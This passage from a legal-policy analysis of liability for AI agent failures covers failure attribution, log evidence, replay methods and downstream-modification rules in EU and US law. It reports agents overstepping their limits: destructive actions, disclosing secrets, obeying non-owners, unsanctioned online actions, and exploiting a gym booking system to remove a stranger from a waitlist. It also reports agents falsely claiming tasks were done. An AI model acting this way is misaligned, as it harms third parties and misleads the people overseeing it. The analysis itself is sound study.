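Some failures are possible only because someone gave the agent more access than it needed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each agent had email, a chat account, lasting memory and unrestricted use of a computer's command line, with no limits on its tools. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

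The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their own systems. One disabled its email program to try to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. The models' training provided some protection, since agents also refused to help send email under a false identity and resisted some attempts at manipulation.

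This exploratory study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. It had no restricted agents for comparison, so it also cannot show how many of the failures tighter permissions would have prevented. But the destructive actions required access that an owner could have withheld. The agents could even rewrite their own operating instructions, so limits written there would have offered little protection.

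Shapira and colleagues ran the agents on separate virtual machines, which let owners choose what each agent could reach. They report that on a personal computer, OpenClaw could reach all local files, credentials and services by default. A safer default might be the cheapest precaution, because the builder sets it once and it also protects users who never open the settings.

Tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also combined capable models with loose limits. In July 2026 AISI investigated 122 runs of a single security exercise and found that in 10 of them an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the runs covered seven models and that 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which points to the model as a cause. But AISI had deliberately given the agents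 internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards, and the law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Stating the prohibitions would have taken a few minutes, though the tests don't show whether it would have been enough.

### The Australian gym booking

An ordinary user can take far fewer precautions than a research institute. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book him into a popular gym class. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found a weakness that let it book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed a stranger from the top of a waiting list on which Andrew was fourth. Andrew told it to undo the removal, but it could not.

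Accounts differ on whether Andrew prompted the agent to remove the stranger. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the agent did this after he asked to move up the list. The Next Web, citing the ABC, says the agent removed the stranger before he asked, while testing what it could do. The order affects how much Andrew could have prevented. The security researcher Florian Roth blames the request, because the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. But if the removal came first, the request cannot have caused it, and Andrew had by then asked only for a gym class.

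Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to limit their access, and to review and approve their actions, particularly when other people may be affected. Using the agent only for low-risk tasks would not have prevented the failure, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. Limiting its access would have been difficult, because the agent needed the booking system and Andrew probably had no simple way to let it book classes without also letting it remove other customers.

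Requiring approval would have worked better if the software had enforced it and described the action plainly. Few people would approve a request to remove a stranger from a waiting list. A written limit might also have helped. The TechRadar writer Graham Barlow now tells every agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This is sensible, but it relies on each user to anticipate a problem that the builder could address for everyone.

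Andrew's best opportunity to prevent the failure probably came when the agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings. If he knew about this, he had a clear warning that it would ignore the gym's rules, and he could have stopped using it at no cost. A court might well find him careless from then on, even if he had been careful at the start.

The gym's software supplier may have been able to prevent this failure at the least cost. Its system checked a customer's authority before some actions but apparently not before this one, and extending the check should have been inexpensive. But Calabresi was concerned with whole categories of accidents. Fixing one booking system protects that system's customers, but the next agent may find a different weakness in another system. An approval step in OpenClaw, or a model trained not to exploit weaknesses it finds, would reduce the risk on every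 site the agent visits. However, OpenClaw is free and open-source, so an injured person might find no solvent builder to sue, and the threat of liability might do little to encourage anyone to add the approval step.

Website operators could also turn away agents that lack basic safeguards. Zhang and Xu propose that platforms should have to admit agents certified as authorized, auditable and secure, but could refuse others. This would give builders a reason to add safeguards even when nobody who was harmed sues. A lawsuit is very unlikely in the gym case, because the loss was a place on a waiting list and, according to The Next Web, nobody appears to have told the person who lost it.

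## Whether a failure can be traced to one company's part of the system

Tests on thousands of runs can show which precautions usually work, but a company that wants its supplier to share a loss has to prove what went wrong in one run. Where the loss is divided according to fault, the company must show that the supplier was careless and that this contributed to the loss. That is difficult even with records as good as those from the PocketOS deletion, where Crane had the agent's conversation and Railway had received the command.

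### Why a single run is hard to explain

An agent may act differently each time it gets the same request. Suppose an agent oversteps its role in 20% of runs, and after an accident its builder reruns the job five times. There is about a one-in-three chance that all five reruns will show no problem (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a clean result proves little. Developers also retire old versions and builders switch models, so the version involved in the accident may no longer be available to test.

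A failure often has several causes. The PocketOS deletion happened because a stray token was available, the model used it, the product didn't pause for approval, and the host didn't require confirmation. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the loss. In law, one loss can have several causes, so the injured person doesn't have to identify the most important one. Having several causes is a bigger problem for companies trying to agree on what percentage of the responsibility each should bear.

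The records are also scattered. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for preserving evidence about agents, points out that no party holds the whole record when agents from several organizations work together. A model developer may have the text that reached its model but not know what a tool did next. Some business customers choose terms under which the developer keeps no copy of their text, usually for good privacy reasons.

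Sardianos and colleagues would record the model version, the sampling settings (which affect how much a model's output varies) and every tool response. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also collect each agent's prompts, its list of tools and the full text it received at every step. A liability dispute would need permissions and approvals as well:

| Company | Records an investigator would need | Question they help to answer |
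| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Exact model version, sampling settings, text received and returned, test results for that version | Did the model have a known tendency to do this? |
| Application builder | System prompt, tools, approval rules, log of every tool call and reply | Did the product allow or encourage it? |
| Integrator | Accounts, tokens and permissions, with the dates of any changes | Did the agent have access it didn't need? |
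| Deployer | The user's request, local rules, approvals given or refused | Did anyone ask for the action or approve it? |
| Host of a tool or data | Command received, key used, result | What actually happened? |

A log that nobody can alter may still leave things out. Sardianos and colleagues would therefore number the entries, so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. Before the agent starts work, they would also have the deployer publish what it intends to record. A court could then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to keep from evidence that has gone missing, a distinction that affects the legal result.

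### Experiments on finding the decisive mistake

Research on automating this work mostly builds on Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, human experts marked the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. When language models were given the log and asked to identify both, the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

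Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on earlier ones, flag steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and trace their effects before choosing the decisive step. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct ranking of films, but a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing that ranking with another, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the second agent's comparison as the decisive step.

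| Method and dataset | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best 2025 method, Who&When | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, own dataset with full records | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, text sample of Who&When Pro | 300 (89 for the agent score) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because injected errors seem easier to find. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying a successful run to a certain point and then injecting an error. When shown the whole log, the same model found the exact step in 69.7% of the Pro sample but in only 17.9% of Who&When.

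Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found one reason for this. On 311 runs from one system in the Pro dataset, a simple word-based classifier picked the faulty step every time. It read each step in isolation, so it was relying on giveaway wording rather than comparing steps. On a different dataset, a similar classifier was right on 65.7% of injected failures but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 54.5% of the natural failures, which is probably closer to what an investigator could expect from a real accident.

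Failures are much harder to trace when records are missing. When Chen and colleagues withheld the text each agent had received and details of the system's design, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 30% to 17%. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best investigating model, which could run the code itself, had an agreement score of 0.833 with human reviewers, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 between the humans. But that task only required classifying the kind of failure in software engineering, which is easier than finding one step among dozens.

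Human experts often disagree about the step too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark 289 logs independently and found differences in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thought the agents should have searched the web first blamed a different step from an analyst who thought writing code first was acceptable. The choice of step also depends on how "decisive" is defined. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, Chen and colleagues blame the later agent. In the PocketOS case, defining the decisive step as the earliest mistake points to the agent's guess, while Chen and colleagues' definition could point to the guardrails that Cursor advertised.

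The biggest limitation for liability is that an "agent" in these experiments is a component of a system, not a company. The two agents in the film example could run on the same developer's model with different instructions from the same builder. Tracing a failure to the second agent doesn't show whether the model or the instructions caused it, so even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether the developer or the builder was responsible.

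### Replaying the accident

Rerunning an agent under controlled conditions is a better test of cause than reading its log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a log can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to a moment before the failure, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. Because an agent's outputs can vary between runs, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times and measures how the outcomes shift, though this method has been validated only on synthetic examples.

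Suppose a deletion recurs in 80 of 100 replays, but in only 20 of 100 when a clear written limit is added. If the limit never causes a deletion itself, it would have prevented about 60 of the 80, or 75%, which is good evidence that the missing limit caused the loss. If the deletion still recurred in 50 replays with the limit, the limit would have prevented only about 30 of the 80, and the claimant would probably fail on this point.

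Replays with a changed action need to be compared with unchanged replays, because a run that failed once may succeed when replayed without any change. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took 62 runs in which agents had reliably failed at simulated back-office work. When they replayed the agent's own action at a random step and let it continue, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They then asked 13 models to study each failed run and replace one action. Grok 4.7's replacements did best, with a success rate 51.3 percentage points above the rate with the original action.

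More than one correction can work. In one of these runs, most models rewrote an email near the end, while two looked up an order nine steps earlier. Rewriting the email succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five when the agent repeated its original actions. Looking up the order succeeded in three of five, compared with none. The legal approach of accepting several causes fits this result better than a search for one decisive step.

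An expert's reruns of an accident could also match one another and still misrepresent what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a test system from copies saved at 24 different points. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but at the higher of two tool-failure rates they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases, because the saved files omitted the position of a random-number generator. The final result never changed, however, and the experiment did not involve an AI model.

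According to *AUDITA* (2026), exact replay is possible with open-weight models, fixed software and an otherwise idle server. It may be impossible with a hosted model, and the developer may have the only copy of an old version. The claimant would then need the defendant's help to run the experiment.

### What this accuracy means on the balance of probabilities

In an English or American civil case, the claimant generally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. German courts usually require more. A tool that identifies the right agent 72.3% of the time does not necessarily meet the lower standard in a given case, because that figure is an average over a dataset. The probability in a given case also depends on how common each kind of fault is.

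Suppose a tool chose between a builder and a model developer with 72.3% accuracy, whichever was at fault, and the builder was at fault in 80 of every 100 disputes. In those 100 disputes, the tool would select the developer about 37 times and be right only about 14 times. A court that relied on the tool alone would usually be wrong when it held the developer responsible. Nobody knows how often each party is at fault in agent accidents, so nobody can reliably correct for this error.

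Consistency is also a problem. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, it chose the same step 74% of the time. A human expert who changed her answer that often would be challenged on it in cross-examination. Errors can also be biased in one direction. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, weaker models too often blamed defects in the task when the agent was at fault, which would repeatedly favor the same side in disputes.

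These tools are still useful for finding the part of a long log that a human expert should examine. A court could give more weight to a tool's conclusion if a replay and the surviving records supported it.

### Who loses when the log is missing

Suppose an agent-controlled warehouse machine injures a visitor, causing her a loss of €500,000. Witnesses saw the machine drive into her. The log would show whether the agent ignored her or an employee had overridden the safety stop, but nobody produces it. If she bears the ordinary burden of proving a defect, she may well lose against the makers, although they had far more control over the evidence than she did.

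Disclosure is the first remedy under the European Union's Product Liability Directive. Article 9 allows a court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. Mondaq's *Defective by design* calls this the directive's most significant innovation. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. But a defendant can't disclose a log it never had, and the duty probably doesn't extend to running new replays.

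**Presumptions** fill part of that gap. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the visitor suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. If she establishes a defect, the court also presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

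If the builder has the log and refuses to hand it over, the court presumes a defect and the builder will probably pay. If nobody kept a log, the visitor can rely on the obvious malfunction or on the excessive difficulty of proving her case. The builder then needs the log too, because it has to show that an employee overrode the safety stop. Manufacturers can fairly object that "excessive difficulty" is vague and that they may pay for a warehouse's poor record-keeping. But the builder, unlike the visitor, can design the product to keep a copy of the log.

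A presumption against the builder doesn't show that the model was defective. The presumptions also seem to help only the injured person, not a company seeking recourse. The builder may therefore pay all €500,000 and then fail to recover the developer's share because the same log is missing.

American courts can infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a jury may do so if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The visitor doesn't have to identify the defect, but she has to address the possibility that an employee caused the accident, which is hard without the log. Negligence law allows a similar inference. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and California's Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses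 in charge of him to explain what had happened. The visitor could argue that the warehouse and the makers should do the same. They would reply that hospital staff have a special duty to an unconscious patient, and that a model developer was never in charge of the machine.

An **adverse inference** is an assumption that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it. In US federal courts, a jury may draw one about lost electronic records only if the company should have preserved them for litigation and meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a claim doesn't justify the inference. A company that never kept logs is therefore in a better position than one that destroyed them, which gives careless companies an incentive not to keep logs. The AI Act's logging duties and the record-keeping rule in the Future of Life Institute's bill would reduce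 that advantage where they apply.

| Rule | What happened to the log | Who probably bears the €500,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary burden of proof | Nobody produces it | Visitor |
| EU disclosure order | Builder has it and refuses | Builder |
| EU presumption from malfunction or excessive difficulty | Nobody kept it | Builder, unless it can rebut the presumption |
| US inference of a defect | Nobody kept it | Builder if the evidence points away from an employee's error; otherwise the visitor |
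| US adverse inference | Warehouse destroyed it to hide its own mistake | Warehouse |
| US adverse inference | Warehouse deleted it routinely, before expecting a claim | Visitor |

### Agents that hire other companies' agents

Finding the cause becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a coordinating agent that divides a request and chooses specialist agents, often from different companies. The component-parts rule assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, but here the coordinating agent selects them during the job. The deployer may not know which agents did the work.

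Suppose a travel company's coordinating agent requests a flight on 3/4, meaning March 4, from another company's booking agent. The booking agent reads the date as April 3 and buys a ticket for that day. Each company can say that its own agent behaved sensibly.

Srinivasan proposes three rules. Companies would have to log every handoff, including the instructions, the output and the developer of each agent. Each agent would need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. Legislators would decide how the companies share liability, for example by presuming that the coordinator's developer is primarily responsible. Common formats for tracing agents' actions already exist, but no law requires companies to use them for this purpose.

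A handoff log would help by showing the ambiguous date immediately, but it wouldn't show whether the coordinator should have written the month in words or the booking agent should have asked what it meant. Logging everything would also spread customers' personal data among more companies. A verified identity might make it possible to trace the developer, but the developer might have no money to pay compensation.

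The presumption would give the injured person an obvious company to sue, and the coordinator's developer can restrict which agents its product hires. But the developer would sometimes pay for another company's hidden defect, and it might respond by allowing only its own agents. Although no human chose the particular combination of agents, as Srinivasan emphasizes, somebody decided to let the coordinator choose freely, and a court could examine whether that decision was reasonable.

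### Dividing blame with a causal graph

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw a graph of how people, companies and AI systems contributed to a harm, and use it to apportion culpability among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. The graph would include evidence about the AI system. The goals its makers gave it help show their intent. Its ability to predict outcomes and any risk warnings in its logs help show what they could have foreseen. Its safeguards help show whether they took reasonable care.

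In the main hypothetical, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's request was lawful, and the agents can't be defendants. A graph would direct the court to the people who set the agent's goals, let it create other agents and left out a safeguard. The graph is a sensible way to organize evidence, and it doesn't require treating the AI system as a legal person.

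Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer who trained a model on material describing a risk can't later claim ignorance of it, although they leave the limits of this rule to the courts. This foresight test could go too far by making almost any harm foreseeable, since a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every risk. Using logged warnings as evidence is more reasonable, but it could lead developers to log fewer of them.

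A graph also depends on records that are often missing, and causal links don't translate directly into percentages. *AUDITA* uses a formal measure that gives a cause a score of 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the number of other things that would have to change before this cause became decisive. In the PocketOS case, the stray token, the missing approval step and the missing confirmation each have *k* = 0, because correcting any one of them would probably have prevented the failure. Each therefore scores 1, for a total of 3. *AUDITA* warns that such scores are not shares of an outcome. A court could hold PocketOS, Anysphere and Railway each a third responsible, but it would be ignoring how careless each company had been.

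## Which downstream changes move responsibility away from the original developer

Even if the records show that a customer's change to an agent caused a failure, courts or lawmakers still have to decide whether the change was large enough to hold the customer responsible as its maker. On almost every view, some changes are large enough. A developer that trained a cautious model shouldn't be responsible forever for whatever other companies turn it into. But every customer writes instructions and connects tools, so if small changes were enough, a developer could escape responsibility for nearly any agent.

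### Five tests

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider in place of the original one. The same applies to anyone who gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

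A provider can reduce the number of later changes that count as substantial by covering more changes in its initial assessment, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. CERRE also finds no direct duty on the company making a substantial change to tell the original provider, which might therefore not know that its role has ended.

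The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a separate test for models. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Computing power is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so a company that keeps the size the same would need about a third as much data as the developer used to reach that threshold. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), the company would need more than 5 trillion, which is over 100,000 times as much as a firm with 50 million tokens of emails and manuals has.

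The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this threshold. A company whose modification does reach it has duties only for that modification. The guidelines don't bind courts or apply to liability law, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on August 24, 2026.

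The European Union's Product Liability Directive borrows its threshold from product-safety law where that law has one. For a high-risk agent, this probably means the AI Act's test. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

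A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects it built in, and the new one can escape liability for a defect in a part its change did not affect. The directive therefore often adds a second company that can be held liable, whereas the AI Act would shift responsibility from the original company to the new one.

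Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, a deployer's change to an AI product can shift responsibility only if the change is deliberate and the developer had not authorized or reasonably anticipated it when the product left the developer's control. The change must also alter the product's purpose, use, function or design from what the developer designed, tested or intended. A change that only reduces risk doesn't qualify. A deployer that makes a qualifying change becomes liable as a developer. The original developer escapes strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the change, so it remains strictly liable if a defect in its model contributed.

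The Future of Life Institute's bill uses the term *substantial alteration* for a downstream change that moves responsibility away from the original developer. Someone other than the developer must have materially changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risk profile in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update. The alteration must also be the legal cause of the harm. The definition excludes routine fine-tuning, prompt engineering, retrieval augmentation (supplying the model with documents to consult) and use within the developer's documentation. It also excludes any modification that the developer knew or should have known its release would make possible.

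The developer has to prove both the alteration and its link to the harm. Replaying the accident with the original and the altered model could help show that link, but the developer still loses if it should have foreseen the change.

### Six changes to the same assistant

Suppose a developer sells an office assistant built on its own model. It hosts the model, offers a fine-tuning service, and documents how to write prompts, connect tools and set permissions. All its materials clearly rule out hiring and other high-risk uses. A customer then makes one of six changes. The table shows whether each change would likely make the customer a provider, a manufacturer or liable as a developer. Courts have not had a chance to apply these tests to an agent, so the answers are interpretations. The column for the directive uses the directive's own two conditions.

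| Customer's change | AI Act (systems) | Commission guidelines (models) | Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes a system prompt | No | No | Probably no | No | No |
| Adds a payment tool | No | No | Unclear | Probably no | Probably no |
| Grants broader access | No | No | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |
| Fine-tunes on company data | No | No | Unclear | Probably no | No, if routine |
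| Removes safety training | No | Unclear | Probably yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uses it to rank job applicants | Yes | No | Unclear | Probably yes, as misuse | Probably no |

Most answers in the AI Act column are "no" because the assistant is not high-risk to begin with. They would be much less certain if the customer had bought an agent already assessed for hiring, because CERRE lists added tools, and even system prompts that unlock new abilities, among the changes that could affect compliance.

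CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer is likely to be making a substantial modification if it uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, adds their performance reviews as new data, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. CERRE finds it harder to say whether the retailer modifies the system by using it for every job it advertises, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cutoff. The cutoff is particularly hard to classify because the retailer changes no code and uses a control the vendor supplied, but it may change who gets rejected. It would make sense to leave the vendor responsible for any setting within the range it assessed, since the vendor could have blocked settings outside that range.

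**Removing safety training** can make a model much more dangerous while using very little computing power, so a threshold based on computing power can miss it. The guidelines' general wording could cover this as a significant change in systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold, which would exempt almost anyone who removes a model's safeguards.

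The two US bills are unclear here for a different reason. Under both, the answer depends on what the developer could have anticipated, and developers know that people try to remove safety training. The Institute's bill lists resistance to such removal among the safeguards a court should consider. The developer might therefore remain the manufacturer, although the customer could be jointly liable as a deployer.

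**Fine-tuning** raises a question of control under the directive. A manufacturer has control over a modification if it authorizes or consents to it. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service arguably consents to ordinary fine-tuning, but hardly to customers using the service to remove safeguards. Under the directive, however, a manufacturer also has control if it can supply updates. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could ever modify a hosted model outside its developer's control. A court would do better to ask whether the developer controlled the particular change. The same question arises for the payment tool, which clearly creates a new hazard, because the developer invited that addition in its documentation.

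**The move into hiring** shifts responsibility under tests based on purpose but mostly not under tests based on the model, because the customer changes the assistant's job without changing the model. The developer's ban on use in hiring could even count against the developer under the AI LEAD Act, since it shows that the developer anticipated this use. But the bill separately makes a deployer liable for intentional misuse, which fits this case better. The directive doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity, so the question of who is responsible hardly matters there.

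Milder uses are harder to classify, even under the AI Act. CERRE describes recruiters who rank applicants themselves but use a general assistant to summarize CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. If such use counts as a change of purpose, many employers will become providers under the Act without realizing it.

### An agent whose behavior drifts

All five tests are easiest to apply when somebody decides to change something. Many agents also change through use, because they store notes about earlier work and read them later. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents and counts 56 in which an agent gradually moved away from its role or from what its user wanted. Most of these involved agents with less autonomy, and the divergence usually came from what the agent had retained from earlier exchanges. In some cases it appeared only in the accumulated results,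 so no single exchange could count as the modification.

Whether an agent's stored memory counts as a change to the product depends partly on what the product includes. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticizes government guidance, including a framework from New South Wales, for describing agents with memory as learning. The software only inserts stored text into the next prompt, and the model's parameters stay the same. This is a good reason to say that nobody has modified the *model*, but a weaker reason to say that nobody has modified the *agent*, which includes its memory. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes feedback through shared memory as an implicit form of self-modification, even without retraining.

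Suppose the logistics firm's hiring agent remembers how recruiters correct its rankings. Over six months, the recruiters reject several applicants with career breaks for reasons unrelated to the breaks. The agent then starts to rank everyone with a career break lower, although nobody intended this.

The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't require a deliberate act, so this drift could qualify. It would not qualify if the software company had determined in advance how the agent could change and documented this in its initial assessment. Nannini and colleagues treat accumulated memory as part of the "adaptiveness after deployment" that the Act already expects of some AI systems. Even if the drift goes beyond the documented limits, the logistics firm becomes the provider only if it *made* the modification, and its recruiters hardly did that by doing their ordinary work.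 The software company probably remains responsible, which seems fair because it chose what the agent would remember and could have tested the effects. The answer might be different if the logistics firm had enabled the agent's memory against the instructions.

The directive leads to a similar result more clearly. According to DataGuidance, continuous learning can substantially modify a product under the directive, and the product then counts as newly supplied. Manufacturers are also liable for later defects in software they still control, so drift can extend their responsibility.

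Drift would not release the developer under either US bill, because one requires a deliberate change by a deployer and the other requires a modification by another person. The Institute's bill is hard on the model developer because the developer remains the manufacturer even if an application builder designed the memory that caused the drift, and would then have to seek contribution from the builder.

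Responsibility is even harder to assign when an agent drifts into a new purpose, as when an AI office assistant starts ranking the job applications in a manager's inbox. CERRE considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to such cases, and a general assistant usually has no initial assessment to compare the new use with. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines would help classify the assistant, but not identify who changed its purpose.

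Small deliberate changes can add up in the same way. Suppose a hiring agent agrees with expert recruiters on 90% of applicants over 50, and each monthly update lowers that figure by one percentage point. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the figure is 78%. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. The check would have to compare the agent with the version originally assessed, not with last month's. CERRE worries about the cost, though a yearly comparison would cost much less than a full assessment after each update. It also wants routine updates to remain exempt, which would benefit companies that update software constantly. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that includes CERRE's paper.

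Undoing the visible change to an agent may not correct its drift. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memory items, and then restored the original description. The agent's responses remained nearly as far from its original ones as they had been before the restoration. The memory may have preserved the change, but the paper cautions that almost any difference in context can alter a model's wording considerably. An investigator should therefore also test the agent with its memory cleared.

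Legal questions about downstream changes will probably come up more often. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents improve through memory while the base model stays unchanged, partly because repeated fine-tuning is expensive and hard to reverse. An agent could change a great deal this way without coming near a threshold based on training.

### When the developer updates the model

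Sometimes the original developer makes the change. Suppose a builder tests a warehouse agent in January, built on a model the developer hosts. In March the developer replaces the model with a version that performs better overall but is less likely to stop for unfamiliar objects. In April a machine the agent controls injures a visitor.

Responsibility stays with the developer in this case. The European Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer must keep its documentation up to date. Under the Institute's bill, the developer's own update cannot count as a substantial alteration by someone else. The update also resets the date for judging what the developer could foresee. By March the developer may have learned a lot about how customers were using and changing its model, which would make it harder to call their changes unexpected.

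If the update made the model defective, and the agent defective as a result, the builder would probably be liable alongside the developer under the directive. The builder consented to receiving updates, so the new version is within its control. Withholding updates would not protect the developer, since a manufacturer that controls the software can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep it safe.

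The AI Act is less clear when the finished product is high-risk. CERRE asks whether a vendor substantially modifies a hiring system when it replaces the general-purpose model inside and the system's accuracy changes significantly. The answer depends on whether the original assessment allowed for such replacements. If the model's developer makes the replacement, the developer could become the provider of a hiring agent it had never seen, because Article 25 makes any "third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider. A regulator would do better to hold the agent's builder responsible for choosing a model that updates automatically.

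Builders can protect themselves by staying on one model version and rerunning their tests before switching. This works only until the developer retires the old version, so builders should also ask for advance notice and a period when both versions are available. These terms would fit naturally in the written agreement that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

An update to one product can also affect others that nobody has changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's AI system to score patients' surgical risk, and other vendors' systems use that score to suggest anesthetic doses and set alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarms may work less well. Each vendor could truthfully say that it had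 made no substantial modification. The hospital, which connected the systems, may be the only organization able to test them together.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model's parameters, run the model and change it. Its developer cannot see most of these changes or force an update onto existing copies.

Releasing a model's weights helps the developer under tests based on control. If a stranger downloads the model, strips out its safety training and sells the result, the stranger becomes a manufacturer under the directive, and the developer can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. Open weights also make it easier to identify who modified the model, because a company that downloads them clearly makes its own changes. When a customer instead fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer might count as the modifier, because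 the Commission's guidelines treat control over the weights as an important factor.

Tests based on foreseeability favor the injured person. A developer that publishes its weights should expect people to remove the safeguards, and under the Future of Life Institute's bill, changes that the release foreseeably made possible don't move responsibility away from the developer. The bill also treats a developer as a manufacturer if the weights it released enabled the harm. The developer could owe compensation for an agent that a stranger deliberately made dangerous. This is defensible for frontier models whose safeguards are easy to remove, because the developer can test for that before release and cannot recall the model afterward. It also gives developers a strong reason not to publish such models.

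The AI LEAD Act is harder to interpret because the bill releases the developer only if a change was "not authorized or reasonably anticipated". The most natural reading is that the developer must have neither authorized the change nor reasonably anticipated it. A license that forbids removing safeguards shows that the developer did not authorize their removal, but also that the developer anticipated it, so under this reading the license might not release the developer.

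A company that modifies an open-weight model may also not know how much computing power was used to train it. If the company cannot estimate the figure, the Commission's guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The ordinary threshold for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be 10²⁶, about 30 times higher. Two companies could therefore make the same modification, and only the one that could not estimate the original model's training compute would become a provider.

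A builder can become a model's provider without changing the model. Under the guidelines, this happens when the developer supplies the model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but the builder puts it into a European product anyway. The builder would then have to document how the developer trained the model, and the developer would have little reason to share that information.

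## Whether anyone should pay when every company took reasonable care

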